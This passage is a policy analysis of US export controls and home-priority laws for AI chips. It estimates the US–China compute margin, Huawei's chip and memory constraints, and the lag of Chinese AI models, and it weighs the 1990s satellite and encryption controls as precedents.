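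A limit on what companies may sell also becomes outdated. The January 2026 rule allows sales of H200-class chips to China, but that permission will be worth less as Chinese buyers come to want newer chips. The rule therefore becomes stricter in effect unless officials rewrite it, which gives sellers a reason to lobby Washington again with each new generation. US officials have made major changes to the chip rules for China at least five times since October 2022, or about once a year. They will probably change or drop the January rule's supply conditions within a few years.

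A statute would be harder to undo than an agency rule. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, four months after issuing it, while oil producers needed two years of campaigning and a deal on the whole federal budget to get the crude oil export ban repealed. This is one reason to take the AI OVERWATCH Act seriously, although it is meant to deny chips to adversaries rather than reserve them for the home market.

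In a glut, a home-priority law would block few exports and could stay on the books for years, as the crude export ban did before shale. The law would also cost Nvidia little in a shortage, so the company would have little reason to spend money trying to get it repealed.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would still block exports during a glut, when Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to organise against it. Jensen Huang may have softened towards the act because chips are now scarce and Nvidia forecasts no sales of data-centre chips to China.

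If Congress passes the act this month, the 18-month minimum for its ban on Blackwell-class sales would end around mid-2028. Bank of America expects the compute shortage to last through 2029. If the claim is right and the shortage lasts that long, Congress or the president will probably extend the ban or apply it to newer chips. If the ban expired during the shortage without either step, that would be evidence against the claim.

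Exceptions are the most likely early sign that a restriction is weakening. American officials allowed exports of processed condensate in 2014 and a crude oil swap with Mexico in 2015, and Congress repealed the export ban that December. For compute, the equivalent would be waivers for Gulf or Japanese buyers, or a series of licences for chips just above a threshold. Nvidia's stock of unsold chips and its delivery times would show whether a surplus was forming. A joint campaign by Nvidia, AMD and the memory makers would show that the companies hurt by the restriction had organised.

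The best sign that a law would last is a threshold that rises automatically, such as one set relative to the best chip on sale in the United States. A law would also be more likely to last if it exempted allies and companies knew the terms before they ordered. Lobbying by cloud companies to keep the law would be stronger evidence than their support for the original bill, because by then they would have money at stake.

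## Would reserving compute widen the leading country's advantage?

Many supporters of home-priority compute laws want the United States to stay ahead of China, whatever happens to prices and waiting times at home. Past energy restrictions are little help in predicting whether such laws would achieve this, because governments that kept oil, gas or coal at home wanted cheap or reliable fuel, and hardly any were trying to preserve a lead over a rival. Even when governments cut off oil to an opponent, as the United States did to Japan in 1941 and Arab producers did to the United States in 1973, they wanted to change its behaviour.

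A lead in fuel also doesn't build on itself, because burning cheap oil this year doesn't make a country better at finding oil next year. A lead in AI may. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a lead in computing power compounds, because more chips make better products, which earn more money for research. OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, so extra chips can improve future models as well as serve current customers.

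The leading country's margin in compute is its usable compute divided by its closest rival's. A chip counts as usable only if it has electricity and working software.

A 20-fold lead in compute doesn't make the leader's AI 20 times better, because developers also need good algorithms, data, power and skilled people. A better training method can save thousands of chips, and competitors often copy it within months. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and Anthropic says it has traced large-scale attempts to Chinese labs. China is better placed in power than in chips. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China is ahead of the United States in energy infrastructure and that far fewer AI researchers now move to America than once did.

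### A worked example of the margin

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, its allies have 10, and the rival makes 5 and imports none. The leader has 20 times as much compute as the rival. If a law moves the allies' 10 units to the leader, that rises only to 22 times.

Suppose the rival had been importing those 10 units, giving it 15 in total and the leader a margin of 6.7. If a law redirects the 10 units to the leader, the margin rises to 22.

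| Case | Leader | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies have the 10 units | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| The leader takes them from its allies | 110 | 5 | 22 |
| The rival imports the 10 units | 100 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Exports to the rival stop, and allies buy the units | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Exports to the rival stop, and the leader buys the units | 110 | 5 | 22 |
| The leader buys the units, and the rival makes 11.5 more | 110 | 16.5 | 6.7 |

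Most of the gain comes from denying chips to the rival. Stopping the exports raises the margin from 6.7 to 20, and giving those chips to home buyers adds only 2 more points. A denial control such as the AI OVERWATCH Act would therefore widen the margin nearly as much as a home-priority law that redirected every chip.

The rival could cancel the gain by making more chips of its own, but it would have to make 11.5 more units, more than tripling its output. The gain from taking chips away from allies is much easier to lose, because the margin would fall from 22 back to 20 if the rival's output rose by just half a unit, from 5 to 5.5. Allies who had lost their chips might allow that increase by relaxing their controls on chipmaking machines. If allies' compute counts on the leader's side, taking their chips gains nothing, because the leader and its allies together have 110 units before and after.

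### How much compute does each country have?

Estimates of the real margin range from about 5 to about 14, mostly because researchers count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large machines by location but notes that customers elsewhere can use many of them through the cloud.

Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022, and put the American share at 72 per cent and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is wider when chips are counted by owner. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them and estimates that Chinese companies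 could use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with the roughly 16 million that King credits to American cloud companies.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Chips by destination since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5% | About 14 |
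| Chips companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones, end of 2025 | About 16 million | About 2.7 million | About 6 |

The last row best fits the definition of usable compute, although it counts some chips twice because Chinese companies rent part of their compute from American clouds. It is also measured in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak calculations per second and ignore memory and software. Huawei's software is immature, so its chips are less useful than this measure implies, though they compare somewhat better on memory speed.

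These figures cover chips already in place, but an export rule affects new ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled across the border. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and how widely developers used 4-bit numbers, a short format that lets Nvidia's Blackwell chips do more calculations per second.

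The bottom of that range looks too low. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 880,000. If every H200 sold to China, each worth about one H100, came out of the American total, sales of about 2.2 million would bring the margin for the year to 6.7, but it would take about 10 million to bring it to 1.2. Chinese companies had ordered a little over 2 million H200s by February 2026, according to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. (This calculation treats all of Nvidia's other customers as American and ignores the chips that Google and Amazon design, two simplifications that pull in opposite directions.)

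On the same numbers, if the United States withheld those 2.2 million chips and sold them at home, Huawei would need to make about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the year to cancel the effect. That is almost four times its expected output.

### What holds Huawei back

Huawei made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured by total processing power, Huawei's output this year is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

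The main shortage is fast memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Huawei will probably use up its share this year. The 1.5 million chips of 2026 break down roughly as follows:

- 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025.
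- 240,000 use fast memory made in China.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

With Chinese-made fast memory alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, when Nvidia may be making nearly 100 million. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply, its output would rise to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Nvidia's 2028 output would still be several times larger.

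The processors are a second obstacle. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on some measures. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates. Huawei's total memory speed is still only 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, but that is about three times its share of calculating speed. Huawei also links 384 chips in a single fast network, compared with Nvidia's 72, and plans to link 8,192. How well these weaker chips work together depends on software, and Huawei has published too little to judge that. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has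 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world.

Forecasts of Chinese output have risen a good deal within a year. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that the million chips the new US rule might allow would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies Chinese output of around 250,000 H100-equivalents. By September the estimate for Huawei alone was three and a half times that. Much of the difference probably comes from the stockpiled memory and Huawei's use of slower memory, but a forecast for 2028 could also be too low.

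### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between the countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models in 2026.

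Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October and called that the lowest on record. These figures can't form one series, since the "record low" of 6 per cent came after Stanford's 2.7. Test scores also have a ceiling, so when the best model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, a rival at 92 per cent looks close even if it needs many months to reach 95.

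The estimated gap between Chinese and US models depends on the index used, even for a single model. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did very well on tests of coding and everyday office work. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on one popular index, which caps scores at 100. On the uncapped capability score it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated from preliminary results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* scaling01 also found that Chinese developers would need longer to reach the leader's present level than the time that has passed since the leader was at theirs. On the central projections, they would need about 9 to 11 months to match a model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

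That forecast still looks reasonable. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

A rough calculation connects the two kinds of gap. If both countries' compute grows by the same factor each year, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level is:

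*lag in years = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country with one-sixth of the leader's compute would be about 18 months behind. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, so algorithms, distillation and the ease of following a known path seem to have closed more than half of the gap.

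In the worked example, taking chips from allies raises the margin from 20 to 22, which adds about one month to the lead by this formula. Taking them from the rival raises it from 6.7 to 22, which adds a year. The real effects are probably smaller, because Chinese developers have done much better than the formula predicts.

Comparing the best models also leaves out how much each country can use them. If two countries have equally good models, the one with six times the compute can run six times as many copies or serve six times as many customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commercial gap is therefore closer to the gap in chips than to the gap in test scores.

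### Does a chip sold to China narrow the lead?

Some argue that reserving compute widens the leading country's advantage almost by definition. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, which roughly agrees with the forecasts of Huawei's output. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the January rule's 50 per cent cap would allow about 890,000, and still expects a serious boost to Chinese labs. It also says that nobody can control who in China uses the chips, so some would help military users the rule is meant to exclude.

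A single batch of chips would soon stop mattering if the computing power sold keeps growing at its recent rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 2.2 million H200s would equal almost 10 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 but less than 4 per cent in 2027. Only repeated sales of newer chips would keep the margin down. This reasoning applies less to the Carnegie argument than to a one-off sale, because a lab that trains a better model this year keeps the customers and the knowledge after the chips are old.

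The opposing side argues that lost sales help build a competitor. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Fair Observer's *How the GAIN AI Act Could Hand the AI Hardware Race* (2025) applies the argument to home-priority laws. It says that Beijing speeds up its own chip programme whenever American supply becomes uncertain, and that a right of first refusal would make it more uncertain. Huawei and Baidu would then have a captive home market in which to learn and grow.

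This argument depends on Chinese factories having room for the extra orders, and at present they don't. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all ordered Ascend chips in bulk, which drove prices up by roughly 20 per cent within weeks, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026). When a supplier is already selling everything it can make, a customer who leaves Nvidia lengthens the queue without increasing output. Nvidia can sell elsewhere whatever China doesn't buy, and it could fund its research without Chinese revenue.

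Nvidia's lost sales in China could help Huawei improve its software even while memory is short. Huawei's software for its Ascend chips is so immature that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on the chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips when they could get them. Developers who can't get them have to find and report the faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. American AI companies have done this for Nvidia for years. The process has barely begun in China, and nobody has measured how much faster it moves when Nvidia's chips are unavailable.

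Higher expected sales would also encourage Chinese memory makers to build more factories, but the results would arrive years later. So the disagreement is partly about timing. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out two cases. If AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy or warfare arrive within two or three years, controls limit China during the period that matters. If they take a decade, China may become self-sufficient first, and the United States will have given up the revenue for nothing. The forecasts for Huawei support the controls for at least four years, since even the optimistic one for 2030 puts the company far behind. They are little guide to the mid-2030s.

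### What China did when it could buy

The January 2026 rule, which offered China American chips again, was close to an experiment. If lost sales drive China's effort to replace those chips, the rule should have slowed that effort.

Chinese companies responded as the argument predicts, and their orders for more than 2 million H200s show that they still preferred Nvidia. But that same month the Chinese government told customs officers to block the chips, and by April Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to Jordamøn. Beijing had treated the weaker H20 in much the same way after Washington approved it in 2025, according to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026).

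In August, Beijing eased its restrictions slightly and let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of H200s, case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington had licensed each buyer to take up to about 100,000 chips. Beijing required most of each allowance to stay outside the mainland, but US terms required the chips to stay in China. Hong Kong seems to satisfy both conditions, which may be one reason the 600,000 stored H200s ended up there. Those idle chips have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

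China's government was therefore willing to give up a great deal of compute to protect its own chip industry, even when it had permission to buy foreign chips. Its plan to replace those chips also predated the American controls of October 2022. China set up national semiconductor funds in 2014 and 2019. Before the January 2026 rule, it had added a third fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, and Shanghai and other cities had started requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers.

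Jordamøn takes the same events as proof that the controls backfired. On this view, three years of restrictions, each tighter or less predictable than the last, taught Chinese planners that they could never rely on American chips, and the offer came too late. That is hard to rule out. The controls plainly changed what companies bought, because Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power only after official Nvidia sales paused. Beijing may also have been bargaining, or may have seen little value in an ageing chip. Renewed sales didn't end substitution in 2026, but that doesn't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips.

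While Beijing refuses the chips and Nvidia forecasts no data-centre sales to China, a home-priority law that puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones does not change the US lead. It would start to matter if Beijing changed its mind, which it might do if its developers do fall nine months behind.

### Satellites and encryption

Two American export controls of the 1990s are closer precedents than any fuel ban because they were meant to keep valuable technology from rivals. In *H200*, Lewis uses both to argue that such controls usually weaken the country that imposes them.

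Until the late 1990s American companies could launch their satellites on Chinese rockets. Officials worried that this cooperation was improving Chinese missiles, and in 1998 Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons. The rules also covered European satellites that contained American parts. European makers replaced those parts, with help from EU subsidies, and advertised the result as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations. Chinese operators bought some of these satellites and launched them on Chinese rockets. American companies lost market share, and some small suppliers left the business. A slump in telecoms after 2000 also cut satellite orders, so the controls don't explain the whole loss. A law signed in January 2013 loosened the rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

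Encryption controls failed faster. For most of the 1990s American companies could freely export only weak encryption, so web browsers came in a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. The weak version used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student with a few hundred borrowed workstations cracked one in under four hours. Foreign companies sold stronger products, which started to displace American ones. The government gave up most of the limits around the end of 1999, and American companies went on to dominate internet software.

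In both cases customers could turn to other suppliers. Strong encryption needed only published mathematics and good programmers, and Europe already had a satellite industry that could replace a few parts. Replacing Nvidia's chips requires processors, fast memory and chip-printing machines that very few companies can make, and most of those companies are subject to American law. That is why European buyers had an alternative to American satellites within a few years, while Huawei has been trying to replace Nvidia's chips since before 2022 and has less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output.

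The makers of satellites and encryption software also had no unmet American demand to turn to, so they lost each blocked sale. Nvidia can sell a blocked chip to another buyer as long as the shortage lasts, so the satellite precedent would apply more strongly in a chip glut.

The satellite rules did most of their commercial damage by restricting sales to friendly countries. A compute law would do the same if it ranked allies behind American buyers, but not if it applied only to countries of concern. The encryption case suggests that such damage can sometimes be undone, though customers can switch back to a browser much more easily than to a chip supplier.

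Lewis also describes the American limits on exporting fast computers in the 1990s. Buyers got around the performance threshold by joining many weaker machines together, and Huawei is now doing something similar with its very large networks of Ascend chips. Almost all of Lewis's examples are failures, and he chose them to argue against chip controls. But he allows a few successes, such as the designs for parts of military jet engines, where the United States protected the manufacturing know-how as well as the parts.

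Chipmaking looks more like jet engines than like encryption. Controls on chip-printing machines and high-bandwidth memory limit China's output most, because they determine how many chips it can make regardless of demand. Of the bills before Congress, only the MATCH Act deals with those machines. It needs the cooperation of allies, and a broad home-priority law would put those allies behind American buyers.
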